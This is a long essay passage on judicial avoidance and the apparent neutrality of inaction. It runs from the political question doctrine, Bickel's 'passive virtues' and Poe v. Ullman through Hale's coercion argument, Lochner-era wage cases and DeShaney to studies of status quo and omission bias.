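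Grove (2015), in *The Lost History of the Political Question Doctrine*, argues that the modern doctrine adds to the Court's power. In the nineteenth century, she finds, "political questions" were mostly questions of fact, such as which country controlled a foreign territory. Judges accepted the president's answer even if they thought it wrong, and then decided the case. They did not treat a political question as a reason to refuse to rule on a constitutional claim. She dates the modern doctrine only from *Baker*, since no majority had adopted the reasoning in *Colegrove*.

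In *Baker*, the justices stopped promising to accept other branches' findings of fact. As "ultimate interpreter of the Constitution", they also claimed the power to decide whether the Constitution commits a matter to another branch, which lets them keep a question or give it away. Grove observes that since 1962 they have mostly used such cases to keep questions for themselves. Before *Rucho*, by Fallon's count, they had ordered a dismissal on this ground only twice since the 1930s, excluding a 2004 case in which they had no majority. Lower courts have done so in hundreds of cases, many about foreign affairs.

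The Court resembles the gatekeeper described in the last section, but it also decides which questions belong to the courts and which to other branches. Grove's argument concerns this control over who decides, so it would hold even if the justices left every question they were asked to another branch. Fallon adds that courts rarely give up a question completely, because judges who leave a matter to another branch can normally still stop that branch from acting entirely outside its authority.

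Weinberg argues that a court cannot leave a dispute undecided. Under the heading "Deciding by Default", she points out that when judges dismiss a suit as political, the defendant wins. She adds that the judges have also conclusively established the validity of whatever the plaintiff was challenging, because no court will now hear a challenge to it. For support, she cites a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court refused to examine Cuba's seizure of property. Justice Byron White protested that courts would have to "render judgment and thereby validate the lawless act".

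White's complaint was strongest in that kind of case, where judges must award the money to someone and can do so only by treating the seizure as valid. It fits *Rucho* less well, because that dismissal closed only the federal courts. State judges could still strike down a map under their own constitutions, and several did. Weinberg found it astonishing that state courts ruled on questions that federal courts called political. She reasoned that if the Constitution entrusts a matter to Congress alone, a state judge should have no more authority to decide it than a federal one. Her argument is weaker where the federal court has not named anyone else to decide.

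Default rulings can also protect people whom a decision might hurt. Weinberg cites *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), in which the Court left it to Congress to resolve disputes about how the Constitution is amended. She suspects the underlying purpose was to shield the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, from claims that the states had never properly ratified it. If so, the Court's refusal to decide kept in place the provision on which *Brown*, *Loving* and *Baker* rest.

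Dimino thinks *Rucho* was in fact a decision on the merits. In his view, a true political question exists when the Constitution limits what officials may do but leaves someone other than judges to enforce the limit. The majority looked for a constitutional limit on partisan maps and found none, which he thinks amounts to ruling that the challengers had no constitutional right against such maps. He agrees that they should have lost, but thinks the justices should have told them they had no such right. If he is right, *Rucho* counts as an ordinary decision in the 1963 sense, like a residents' board's vote to keep the present parking. The majority, however, said it had no power to rule.

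### A court's agenda

Jan Deutsch brought Bachrach and Baratz into the legal debate in 1968, and Nelson Polsby answered him in the same law review. Polsby's earlier worry about which non-events to study applies less to courts than to towns, because a lawsuit leaves a record of what the plaintiff wanted, who opposed her, and when the judges turned her away. In *Naim*, the votes and memoranda also survive.

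The record omits claims that lawyers no longer bring, though. After *Rucho*, a lawyer whose client objects to a partisan map has no reason to file a federal claim on that ground. Abstention in one case can thus produce agenda exclusion in later ones. A researcher who counted dismissals in the years after 2019 might find few and wrongly conclude that voters had stopped objecting.

The justices also choose divisive questions when they could avoid them. Alexander Bickel's defence of the "passive virtues" assumed that the Court would use its control of the agenda to stay out of politics. Johnson calls the opposite habit the "active vices". His leading example is *Citizens United* (2010), about political spending by corporations. The group that brought the case had given up its broadest constitutional challenge, but the justices ordered the parties to argue whether the Court should overrule two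 of its precedents, and then largely overruled them.

Johnson also studied what happens when the justices add questions to a petition or remove them. More interest groups file briefs in these cases, and a five-to-four split is significantly more likely. Both results hold after he controls for other features of the cases, although no controls can fully capture how contentious a case already was. The finding makes it less persuasive for judges to decline a case because it is politically explosive, a common excuse for abstention, since they need to explain why they sought out another case that was just as explosive.

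Avoiding a question can even change the law. *Active Avoidance* (2015), by Neal Katyal and Thomas Schmidt, examines cases where judges interpret a statute so that they need not decide whether it is constitutional. The statute survives, but the judges may have to give it a meaning that the legislature did not intend. To explain why they are avoiding the constitutional question, they also often describe a new constitutional doubt, which a later court can cite as though it were settled.

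The clearest example involves the Voting Rights Act, which required certain places, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In 2009 a small Texas utility district asked the Supreme Court either to exempt it or to strike the requirement down. The justices interpreted the statute broadly enough to let the district seek an exemption, and left the requirement in force. They also wrote that the Act raised serious constitutional questions, partly because it treated some states differently from others. Eight justices joined that opinion, including several who supported the Act and may have thought they were saving it.

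Congress did not update the law. In 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, five justices relied heavily on the 2009 opinion when they struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The same day, Texas officials announced that they would begin enforcing a voter identification law that the approval requirement had blocked.

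## Whether declining to decide differs from upholding the law

When a court declines to decide a challenge to a law, the short-term effect is the same as if it had upheld the law, because the police can still enforce it. Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor and former clerk to Frankfurter, accepted this, but he built the best-known defence of abstention on the claim that the two outcomes have different later effects.

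### Bickel's three choices

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), Bickel wrote that justices reviewing a statute have three choices. They may strike it down as inconsistent with principle, validate it as consistent with principle, or "do neither" (quoted in Haltom and Silverstein, *The Scholarly Tradition Revisited*).

Bickel wanted courts to be able to decline to decide when judges think a law is unconstitutional but fear the consequences of saying so. Nobody elects the justices, and they depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If they could only strike down a law or uphold it, they would sometimes have to either provoke defiance or declare a bad law sound. Declining to decide would let them wait without endorsing the law. Bickel's model was Abraham Lincoln, who held that slavery was wrong in principle but for years did not propose to abolish it where it already existed.

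The clearest difference between upholding a law and declining to rule on it is precedent. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law by five votes to four. A year later, a federal appeals court relied on that ruling to reject a woman's claim that the FBI had refused to hire her because she was a lesbian, although her case had nothing to do with Georgia or its criminal law. The justices did not overrule *Bowers* until 2003. Delaney (2016) notes in *Analyzing Avoidance* that gay rights groups cited that seventeen-year wait in 2008, when they urged couples not to sue over marriage. If the justices had dismissed the Georgia case because the plaintiff had sued too early, they would have set a precedent only about timing.

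Bickel also thought that upholding a law gives it political support, an effect he called legitimation. Supporters of a doubtful statute can tell its critics that the highest court has approved it. Justice Robert Jackson made a related point in 1944, when the Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote that a military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but that a judicial opinion justifying it would lie about "like a loaded weapon".

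A court that has not ruled on a law leaves other people free to settle the question. Legislators can repeal the law without contradicting the judges, and later judges can strike it down without overruling an earlier decision. Bickel hoped the justices would encourage this by hinting at their doubts when they dismissed a case.

In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a Minnesota couple's appeal over same-sex marriage in one sentence, for want of a "substantial federal question". The law obliged the Court to decide appeals of that kind, so the dismissal counted as a ruling on the merits, and judges were still citing it against same-sex couples in 2014. Tigar had pointed out in 1970, in *Judicial Power, the "Political Question Doctrine," and Foreign Relations*, that dismissing an appeal summarily is not, technically, a way to avoid the merits.

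### From Poe to Griswold

In 1879 Connecticut made it a crime to use a contraceptive, even within marriage, and under its general law on accessories a doctor who advised a patient to use one was guilty too. The Supreme Court dismissed a doctor's challenge in 1943 because he had cited the danger to his patients and not any threat to himself. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), patients challenged the ban as well. One, who sued as Pauline Poe, had lost three babies soon after birth. Another had nearly died in pregnancy. Their doctor, C. Lee Buxton of Yale, said the ban kept him from giving them the advice they needed.

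The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Frankfurter, writing for four of the five, noted that the state had apparently prosecuted people under the ban only once, in a test case that it then dropped. Drugstores sold contraceptives openly. He concluded that the patients and their doctor faced no real threat of prosecution, so there was no dispute for a court to resolve. Justice William Brennan agreed to the dismissal but thought the real dispute was over birth control clinics, and that the Court could wait to resolve it until the state tried to close one.

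Bickel admired the result. In a passage Delaney quotes, Bickel described the justices as holding "a sort of colloquy with the political institutions" that invited a responsible decision from the legislature. He also favoured the old idea of desuetude, under which a law that officials have long left unenforced lapses unless legislators renew it. Desuetude would have changed the default, because Connecticut's legislators would have had to vote for the ban to keep it.

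Frankfurter's evidence has the same weakness that critics found in studies of power that looked only at open conflict. Connecticut's clinics had closed after the test case in 1940 and stayed closed, so prosecutors had nobody to charge. A married woman with a private doctor could usually get contraceptives discreetly, but women who would have relied on a clinic could not. The ban looked like a dead letter partly because it worked so well against them.

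In November 1961 Buxton and Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood League, opened a clinic in New Haven so that the courts would have to rule on the ban. The police arrested them within days, and a court fined each of them $100. The legislature did not repeal the ban. In June 1965, in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two as an invasion of married couples' privacy.

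The delay left Connecticut's poorer women without clinics for another four years, and someone had to commit a crime to get a ruling. Whether the delay had any benefit depends on what the justices would have done in 1961. If they had upheld the ban, Griswold's lawyers would have had to persuade them to overrule a recent decision, and the example of *Bowers* suggests that this could have taken much longer than four years.

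Five of the seven justices who voted against the ban in 1965 had already been on the Court in 1961, so there may have been a majority to strike it down then. But such a count is uncertain. Justice Potter Stewart hinted in 1961 that he might side with the patients, yet he voted to keep the law four years later. *Poe* gives Bickel some support on precedent, since the dismissal left the justices free to rule as they liked, but none on politics, because the responsible legislative decision never came.

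### Principle in some cases only

Bickel wanted judges to follow principle strictly when deciding a case, but let them weigh expediency when choosing whether to decide it. In *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964), the law professor Gerald Gunther mocked this as "the 100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". A principle restrains judges only if they must follow it even when the result is inconvenient. If they can decline inconvenient cases, they can look principled in every opinion they publish while applying their principles only when it suits them.

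Gunther's best example was *Naim*, the Virginia marriage case. He reasoned that if *Brown v. Board of Education* had made race a forbidden ground for legislation, the marriage ban was invalid whatever white Southerners thought of it. In 1965 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained more gently that Bickel had tried to have his constitutional law "both ways".

Bickel's defenders can answer that upholding the Virginia ban might have been worse than dismissing the case. To uphold it, the justices would have needed a reason why a state may sometimes classify people by race, and segregationists would have used that reason against *Brown*. This answer works only if the justices would otherwise have upheld the ban. If they would have struck it down, the dismissal protected the Court from an angry reaction but let the ban keep couples from marrying.

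Other critics thought judges had no right to make this choice at all. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1821 that the Court has "no more right to decline the exercise of jurisdiction which is given" than to seize jurisdiction it lacks. Wechsler (1959), in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, argued that courts have a duty to decide every constitutional case that meets the jurisdictional and procedural requirements. He allowed abstention only on questions that the Constitution itself assigns to another part of government. Tigar agreed that federal judges have no general discretion to refuse cases, and concluded that they could and sometimes must rule on whether the American war in Indochina was legal.

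The duty to decide is strongest in trial courts, where a plaintiff has nowhere else to go. It is weakest in the modern Supreme Court, because Congress has let the justices choose nearly all of their cases since 1988. Wechsler foresaw this difficulty and wanted statutes to determine more of the docket. The duty would not have settled *Poe* either. Frankfurter dismissed the case on the ground that the patients faced no real threat, and Wechsler did not want judges to rule on imaginary disputes. The arrests that November are a stronger argument against Frankfurter's reasoning than any general rule about jurisdiction.

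### Whose cases wait

Even if abstention is sometimes wise, it may harm the same people repeatedly. Lisa Kloppenberg's book *Playing It Safe* (2001), which Cass Sunstein reviewed critically in The New Republic, attacks judicial avoidance at length, mostly through cases about race, sex, sexual orientation, language and the environment. One example is *Allen v. Wright* (1984), in which the parents of black schoolchildren objected that the tax authorities were allowing tax breaks for private schools that discriminated by race. The justices held that the parents could not show that the policy had harmed them in particular, and never ruled on whether it was lawful.

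Kloppenberg contrasts such cases with disputes about the powers of the states, which the same Court took up eagerly and mostly decided against Congress. If this pattern is general, avoidance is hardest on people who went to court because they had little hope of winning in a legislature, whereas a state government that loses in court can still turn to its senators and draw on its own budget.

But a set of chosen examples can't show how general the pattern is. Sunstein complained that Kloppenberg had not checked whether earlier Courts avoided hard questions just as often. Some of her cases also ended differently than her argument would suggest. Arizona's voters made English the official language in 1988, and an employee who wanted to speak Spanish to the public sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the employee's case in 1997 because she had left her job, and suggested that federal judges should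 ask state courts what such laws mean. The next year, Arizona's own supreme court struck the measure down.

Avoidance has also protected programmes that help minorities. Marco DeFunis, a white applicant rejected by the University of Washington's law school, claimed that its admissions policy discriminated against him. A lower court ordered the school to admit him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1974 because he was by then about to graduate, and universities went on considering race.

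Sunstein defends avoidance on the ground that judges often do not know enough to bind everyone else. They may lack information about the military or the internet, or five justices may be unable to agree on anything broader than the result. These are better reasons for a narrow ruling than for no ruling, since a narrow ruling can still decide the case in the plaintiff's favour.

### Courts that choose who bears the delay

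In 1958 the Supreme Court avoided a constitutional question but still ruled for the challenger. The State Department had refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent because of his alleged Communist ties. The Court held that the secretary of state could not do this without clear authorisation from Congress, which Congress had not given. It did not decide whether the Constitution lets the government keep Communists from travelling. Kent could travel, and people who wanted to restore the restriction had to get Congress to authorise it.

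Israel's Supreme Court did something similar in 1999, when it ruled that the security service could not use violent interrogation methods on suspected terrorists without legislation. It took no position on whether parliament could permit them. In both cases the largest question stayed open, as Bickel wanted, but the default favoured the individual while politicians debated.

Delaney compared when and how openly the highest courts in several legal systems avoid contentious questions. The US Supreme Court usually avoids them at the start of a case and gives no reasons. In December 2015, days after a mass shooting in California, it declined to review a ban on assault weapons in an Illinois town. City councils elsewhere could not tell whether the justices approved of such bans, wanted to wait for a calmer moment, or were unsure of the law.

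South Africa's Constitutional Court generally hears the case, rules on the right, and leaves part of the remedy to parliament. In *Minister of Home Affairs v. Fourie* (2005), a case about two women who wanted to marry, it held that excluding same-sex couples from marriage violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. As Delaney recounts, the public strongly opposed same-sex marriage and leaders of the governing party disagreed about gay rights, so the court could count on neither for support. It gave parliament a year to change the law, explaining that the foundation for a new understanding of marriage had to be "steadily and securely laid".

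The judges also ruled that if parliament did nothing within twelve months, the words "or spouse" would automatically become part of the Marriage Act, and same-sex couples could marry under it. Legislators could choose how to change the law, but they could not prevent the change by failing to act. They passed a Civil Union Act that took effect the day before the deadline. One judge, Kate O'Regan, objected to the delay because she thought people who prove a violation of their rights should ordinarily get relief at once.

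Her objection is stronger when the law left in force is a criminal one. In 2013 Canada's Supreme Court found that laws on prostitution, including a ban on brothels, endangered sex workers, but it kept them in force for a year so that parliament could replace them. During that year, the sex workers who had won the case could still be prosecuted under those laws.

The European Court of Human Rights has shown that judges can uphold a law and still keep the question open. In 1986 it rejected a complaint from Mark Rees, a transgender man whom British officials would not let change the sex on his birth certificate. The judges said the law across Europe was in transition, and in later cases they told governments to keep the matter under review. In 2002, in a case brought by Christine Goodwin, they ruled unanimously that Britain could no longer refuse. The court could change course partly because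 it does not treat its own precedents as strictly binding. Rees had still lost, and it took sixteen years for someone in his position to win.

Delaney suggests that courts have more productive exchanges with legislators when they avoid a question late in a case and are candid about it, because legislators then know what the judges think and what they are waiting for. But a court that openly waits for public agreement may find it harder to protect an unpopular minority later. Her comparison of a few countries illustrates these effects but does not measure them. She also assumes that such exchanges strengthen a court's standing, which she acknowledges researchers have yet to establish.

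### What the public makes of silence

Bickel's argument about legitimation depends on the claim that people accept a law more readily after a court upholds it than after a court declines to rule. Gunther doubted that most people would notice the difference. He pointed out that many already take a ruling that a law is constitutional to mean that the law is wise, and argued that such an inattentive public would probably mistake a dismissal for approval too.

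Haltom and Silverstein compared newspaper editorials on the DeFunis dismissal with editorials on *Regents v. Bakke* (1978), in which the justices finally ruled on race in university admissions. They chose editorials because they expected editorial writers to follow the Court more closely than most readers do. Only one editorial mistook the dismissal for a ruling on the merits, so at least some laypeople can tell the difference.

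Of 33 editorials on the dismissal of *DeFunis*, however, 52 percent criticised the Court and 6 percent approved. Of 69 on *Bakke*, 10 percent criticised the Court and 42 percent approved. At least half of the newspapers that had attacked the dismissal and later commented on *Bakke* welcomed that ruling, which suggests they had objected mainly to the Court's refusal to decide.

This counts against Bickel's hope that avoidance protects a court's reputation, at least in a famous case. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because there was only one dismissal and *Bakke* gave each side something. Law & Liberty's *Why the Supreme Court Is Activating the Passive Virtues* argues more broadly, but without figures, that avoidance gains the Court little because only its most prominent decisions affect its popularity.

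Neither the editorials nor the Court's popularity can show whether people accept a *law* more readily once judges have upheld it. Two studies of public opinion come closer. Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki reported in 1989 that after *Roe v. Wade* Americans became more supportive of abortion for health reasons but more divided over abortion by choice. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found in 2017 that the Supreme Court's ruling for same-sex marriage led people to think that more Americans supported it, but hardly changed their own opinions. But in both cases the justices struck down existing laws. A ruling that leaves a law in force is less dramatic and might affect opinion less.

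Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that the justices had upheld a law and others that they had declined to hear the case, then comparing how willing each group was to accept the law. But this experiment could miss the people whose reactions matter most. Virginia judges knew the difference between a dismissal and a ruling, but they still later relied on the dismissal of *Naim* to defend the marriage ban.

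## Why leaving things as they are looks neutral

Virginia went on enforcing its marriage ban after the Supreme Court dismissed *Naim*, yet many people would say the justices had intervened less than if they had struck the ban down. Similarly, the residents' board may announce that it takes no position on parking, but it will still tow a car that a household from the street leaves in a reserved space. Hardly anyone would call the towing a position on parking, because the reserved spaces seem simply how things are. In the 1920s Robert Hale, an American economist and lawyer, argued that enforcing existing rights is as much a choice as changing them.

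### The law behind a wage bargain

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and provide a few services, but mostly to leave economic life alone. He believed that people would then face little coercion. Hale replied that they would face a great deal, because a state that protects property has to coerce people who do not own it.

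When the state protects an owner, it leaves him alone and forces everyone else, even peaceful people, to keep off his property. A hungry man who quietly picks up a loaf in an empty bakery has hurt nobody, but the police will stop him. The owner can lift this ban whenever he likes and charge for doing so. In Hale's example, a person pays five cents for legal permission to eat a bag of peanuts.

A job works the same way. A worker with no savings still has to eat. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids him to eat any particular food unless its owner agrees, and owners seldom agree without payment. To grow food he would need land, and to make goods to sell he would need machinery, both of which other people own. Unless one of these owners makes an exception, he has to work for an employer on terms the employer will accept.

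The worker can put pressure on the employer too. An employer would have to feed even a slave or a horse, but he pays a free worker more than the cost of food largely because the worker might leave. Hale called this coercion as well, and did not mean it as a criticism of high wages. In his view, what each side gets depends on how much harm it can do by walking away.

Suppose a baker adds $30 a week to a bakery's earnings and needs $10 a week to live. Any wage between those figures leaves both sides better off than if they made no deal. If equally good bakers will work for $12, the owner has no reason to pay more. Now suppose the law let anyone farm idle land, and a baker could raise $18 worth of food there each week. He and his rivals would turn down anything less than $18, provided they disliked farming no more than baking. Keeping trespass law strict therefore holds the wage at $12 instead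 of $18. Neither version of the law mentions wages, but a legislature that declines to regulate wages is still enforcing rules that help set them.

Hale concluded that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would not change the amount of legal constraint, only who exercised it. This part of his argument has drawn the most criticism. The essay *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) objects that his logic covers far more than property. A person who refuses to give up a kidney also relies on a legal right to keep others away. If that refusal is coercive, the word "coercive" no longer identifies anything objectionable.

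Hale would have accepted much of this, since he wrote that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". The objection refutes anyone who cites him to prove that markets are unjust. But his narrower point still holds, because a state that enforces trespass law is intervening. The law against taking kidneys is also a choice, though almost everyone can justify it.

### A subsidy, but to whom?

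Hale's argument bears on a series of American cases about workers. New York had fined a bakery owner, Joseph Lochner, for letting an employee work more than 60 hours in a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down the limit 5–4 because it interfered with the freedom of employers and employees to make contracts. In 1923, the year of Hale's article, the Court struck down the District of Columbia's minimum wage for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*. The majority described the law as forcing an employer to support a needy person for whose poverty he was not responsible.

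The U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself in 1937. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington state, sued for the difference between her pay and the state minimum for women, which was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* upheld the minimum and overruled *Adkins*. In a passage that the National Constitution Center reprints, he pointed out that when employers pay less than a living wage, taxpayers have to make up what the workers lose, and he wrote that the community did not have to provide "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

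Parrish had earned about 25 cents an hour, or $12 for a full week. If a woman needed $14.50 a week to live, her family, a charity or the taxpayer had to provide the other $2.50. On the *Adkins* view, a law that made the hotel pay it would take $2.50 from the hotel, while on Hughes's view, the lack of such a law would let the hotel take $2.50 from the community. The *Adkins* majority's baseline was whatever wage the parties would agree to under the ordinary law of property and contract, and Hughes's was the cost of living.

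Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on this contrast. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), he argued that the judges' main mistake in *Lochner* was treating the market under the common law as part of nature, not overruling a legislature. The common law is the body of rules on property, contract and injury that judges develop case by case. Because the judges measured every statute against this market, he argued, laws redistributing wealth looked like interference.

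In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), Sunstein called this way of thinking "status quo neutrality". Under the definition Bennett quotes in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, the baseline is what people and groups now have, including property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences. A government then looks neutral if it respects this distribution and partisan if it departs from it.

Sunstein still wanted government to be neutral, but in a different sense. *The Constitution of Reasons* (West, 1994) explains that he considered a government neutral when it could justify its policies by reasons that concern the public as a whole, whether it was changing things or leaving them alone. On this view, judges should be less suspicious of laws that try to correct an unjust distribution, such as limits on campaign spending. They should also be readier to question common-law rules, for example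 when the owner of a shopping centre uses trespass law to keep out people who want to discuss politics there.

The phrase "status quo" can mislead, though. Washington had passed its minimum wage law in 1913, and it was in force throughout Parrish's time at the hotel, so the hotel was asking judges to change the existing law. The *Adkins* majority had likewise compared a statute with the rules that would have applied without it. Judges who take the common law as their baseline may have to upset arrangements that people have lived with for decades, which judges who merely preferred inaction would not do.

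In *A State of Inaction*, Orbach (2015) finds a similar assumption in the vocabulary of economic policy. Critics apply terms such as "government failure" and "regulatory capture" mainly to what governments do, although interest groups also lobby to keep governments from acting. A business that is free to pollute profits at other people's expense, much as the steel mill in Gary did. Orbach links such inaction to the growing incomes of the richest 1 percent of Americans, whose share of income fell when Congress regulated finance in the 1930s and rose after deregulation. The timing suggests a connection, but Orbach accepts that technology and globalisation also helped the rich.

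### What the justices believed

Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, disputes Sunstein's claims that the justices of the *Lochner* period regarded the common law as natural, that they were trying to preserve a natural distribution of wealth, and that the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it recognised government inaction as the wrong baseline.

Good evidence supports his first point. In 1917 the Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law, which replaced the common-law rules on who pays for accidents at work. It held that nobody has a vested right to keep a legal rule unchanged. Justices who thought the common-law rules were natural would hardly have let a legislature replace them.

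Bernstein has also shown that *Lochner* was more than a contest between rich and poor. His blog post *Lochner v. New York Paper* describes the limit on hours as partly the product of a struggle among rival bakers. Established bakers, recent immigrants, large unionised bakeries and small old-fashioned ones all had a stake. A limit that big mechanised bakeries could easily meet might have driven some small ones out of business.

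Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article was not a work of legal history and called Bernstein's "extremely valuable", but argued that Bernstein had neglected the police power, a state's general authority to protect health, safety and morals. He wrote that between 1905 and 1937 the justices did not think this power allowed a state to require minimum wages or maximum hours, and that common-law baselines helped to explain why.

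Sunstein overstates the point about hours, because Hughes listed limits on hours that the Court had upheld for miners, factory workers and women. His position is stronger on wages. The majority in *Adkins* could describe a minimum wage as forced support only by assuming that an employer owes a worker nothing beyond the agreed wage.

Hughes's opinion also gives some support to Bernstein's account of why the Court changed course. Most of the opinion argues that liberty is subject to reasonable regulation and that legislators may protect workers with little bargaining power. Hughes made the remark about a subsidy only afterwards, as an "additional" consideration. Sunstein may therefore have found a better argument in the opinion than the one the justices mainly relied on. Even so, Hale's account of the wage bargain does not depend on what any judge believed in 1905.

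### Joshua DeShaney

The baseline argument is harder to assess when the harm comes from a private person and officials fail to stop it. Joshua DeShaney lived with his father, Randy, in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) describes what the county knew. In January 1982 Randy's second wife told the police that he had hit the boy. A year later a hospital found bruises on Joshua, and a juvenile court placed him in the hospital's temporary custody. Three days later a team of officials and medical staff decided there was too little evidence to keep him, and the court sent him home. A caseworker visited monthly for six months, noted suspicious injuries to his head and did nothing more. In March 1984 Randy beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

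Joshua and his mother sued the county for depriving him of liberty without due process of law. They lost six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people and does not guarantee them protection from each other. A state must care for prisoners because it has taken away their ability to care for themselves. But Joshua was in his father's custody, and in Rehnquist's view the county had neither created the danger nor made him more vulnerable to it.

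In DeShaney v. Winnebago County, the majority held that the Due Process Clause imposes no general duty on the state to protect people from private violence. Some accounts describe this less precisely as a ruling that a failure to protect is not state action. Rehnquist also relied on a baseline, arguing that when the state returned Joshua to his father, it left him no worse off than if it had never acted at all.

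By Hale's method, the state had acted. A Wyoming court had awarded Randy custody of Joshua, and if a neighbour had taken the boy away to keep him safe, the police would have had to bring him back. The law was keeping other people away from Joshua, much as it keeps the hungry man away from the loaf. West attributes the general point to Sunstein, who argued that failing to protect someone from violence is more than inaction, because the law helped to create the situation.

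Hale had also noticed that people tend to describe a failure to act as an act when they believe the person had a duty. They say that a driver who did not brake in time "ran over" the victim, although his fault was failing to stop. If Hale is right, calling the county's conduct "inaction" may only restate the conclusion that it had no duty to Joshua.

In dissent, Justice William Brennan wrote that "inaction can be every bit as abusive of power as action", but his argument was more limited than Hale's. According to the encyclopedia entry *Deshaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services*, he argued that the state had encouraged people to rely on the department it created to protect children in Joshua's position. Brennan thought that anyone who reported suspicions to the department would feel that their job was done. Without the department, some of them might have done more, so its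 inaction could have left Joshua worse off than if it had never existed.

Brennan's argument depends on what other people would have done, which a court can at least investigate. Hale's applies to almost any assault, because some property or custody law is always in the background. If custody law makes the state responsible for Joshua's injuries, similar reasoning could make it responsible for any crime behind a locked door. MPR News' *The sad end of 'poor Joshua'* (2015) quotes the columnist Ellen Goodman, who feared that the opposite ruling would have let people sue any firefighter, police officer, ambulance driver or social worker. Rehnquist wrote that social workers who removed a child too soon could expect to be accused of breaking up a family.

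These are serious reasons for not letting Joshua sue, but they don't show that the county was neutral between him and his father. In *Soundings and Silences*, Tribe would leave most private conduct outside the Constitution, but he thinks it proper to hold a state responsible if it knowingly permits a beating. He and Rehnquist agree that a state violates the guarantee of equal protection if it withholds its protection from a disfavoured minority. A judge in such a case can use the protection that other people receive as the baseline and doesn't need a theory of what is natural.

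### Reasons for leaving things alone

Sunstein's demand for reasons seems to have no natural limit. Rivkin, in *The Partial Constitution or the Sunstein Constitution?*, points out that Sunstein treats all existing social and economic arrangements as results of past government decisions. On that view, a government could not tolerate an unjust arrangement any more than it could create one. Rivkin expected judges to end up closely examining every policy, under an all-powerful national government.

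West's reading weakens the complaint about judges, since she finds that Sunstein left most of the correcting to legislatures. But a legislature always leaves countless things undone and cannot justify each omission. Polsby had the same difficulty with non-events. One way to limit the demand for justification is to require reasons only when somebody has raised a matter. The residents' board would then have to explain why it declined to rule on parking, but nobody would have to explain why neighbours who never complained still park in the street. The drawback is that this helps people who can already get a hearing.

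Bennett doubts that Sunstein himself avoided relying on the status quo. Sunstein defended private property because it lets people plan, invest and stay independent of officials' whims. Bennett asks how that security could survive a constant demand for reasons. If officials weigh each new restriction on property separately, many small ones could add up to the insecurity Sunstein feared. If they weigh them all together, they have to reopen old questions every time they consider a new one. Sunstein also favoured much more regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers. American law already drew that distinction, and Bennett could explain Sunstein's acceptance of it only as respect for existing practice.

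The apartment building illustrates the case for settled expectations. A family that bought a large flat last year paid more for it because it came with a parking space. The family had no part in the original allocation, and the owner who profited from it may have moved away. If the board reassigns the space, the family loses something it paid for, and future buyers will trust the board's promises less.

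That is a good reason to keep the allocation, and Sunstein asked governments to give such reasons. If the board states its reason openly, the households in the street can answer it. They might suggest reassigning each space only when its flat is next sold, with several years' notice.

### Why doing nothing feels neutral

Inaction may also look neutral because of how people make decisions. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave 486 students imaginary choices. Some read that they had inherited money and could choose among several investments. Others read that most of the inheritance was already in one of those investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. An option usually attracted more people when the questionnaire presented it as the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options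 would split the students evenly under neutral wording, presenting one as the status quo would shift the split to 59 percent to 41 in its favor.

In 1991, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo found a larger effect among electricity customers in California. About 60 percent of those with reliable power liked their current service best, and fewer than 6 percent wanted less reliable power at a 30 percent discount. Among those with frequent power cuts, 58 percent also liked their current service best, and fewer than 6 percent would pay 30 percent more for reliable power. Some of these customers may have adapted sensibly, for example by buying a generator, so the survey is weaker evidence of bias than the experiment.

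Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 scenarios in two online experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and published the results in 2021. They found clear support for the bias in three but not in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

Other experiments compare harm that someone causes with harm that someone allows. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but might kill some children. They asked how many deaths from the vaccine people would tolerate before refusing it for their own child. A parent who wants only to give the child the best chance of living should accept any number below 10. Many participants set a lower limit, and theirs averaged about 5. They preferred a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller one from acting, a pattern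 known as omission bias.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed this finding in 2003. They argued that the way the question was asked had exaggerated the reluctance, and their own vaccination experiments showed little sign of a general bias.

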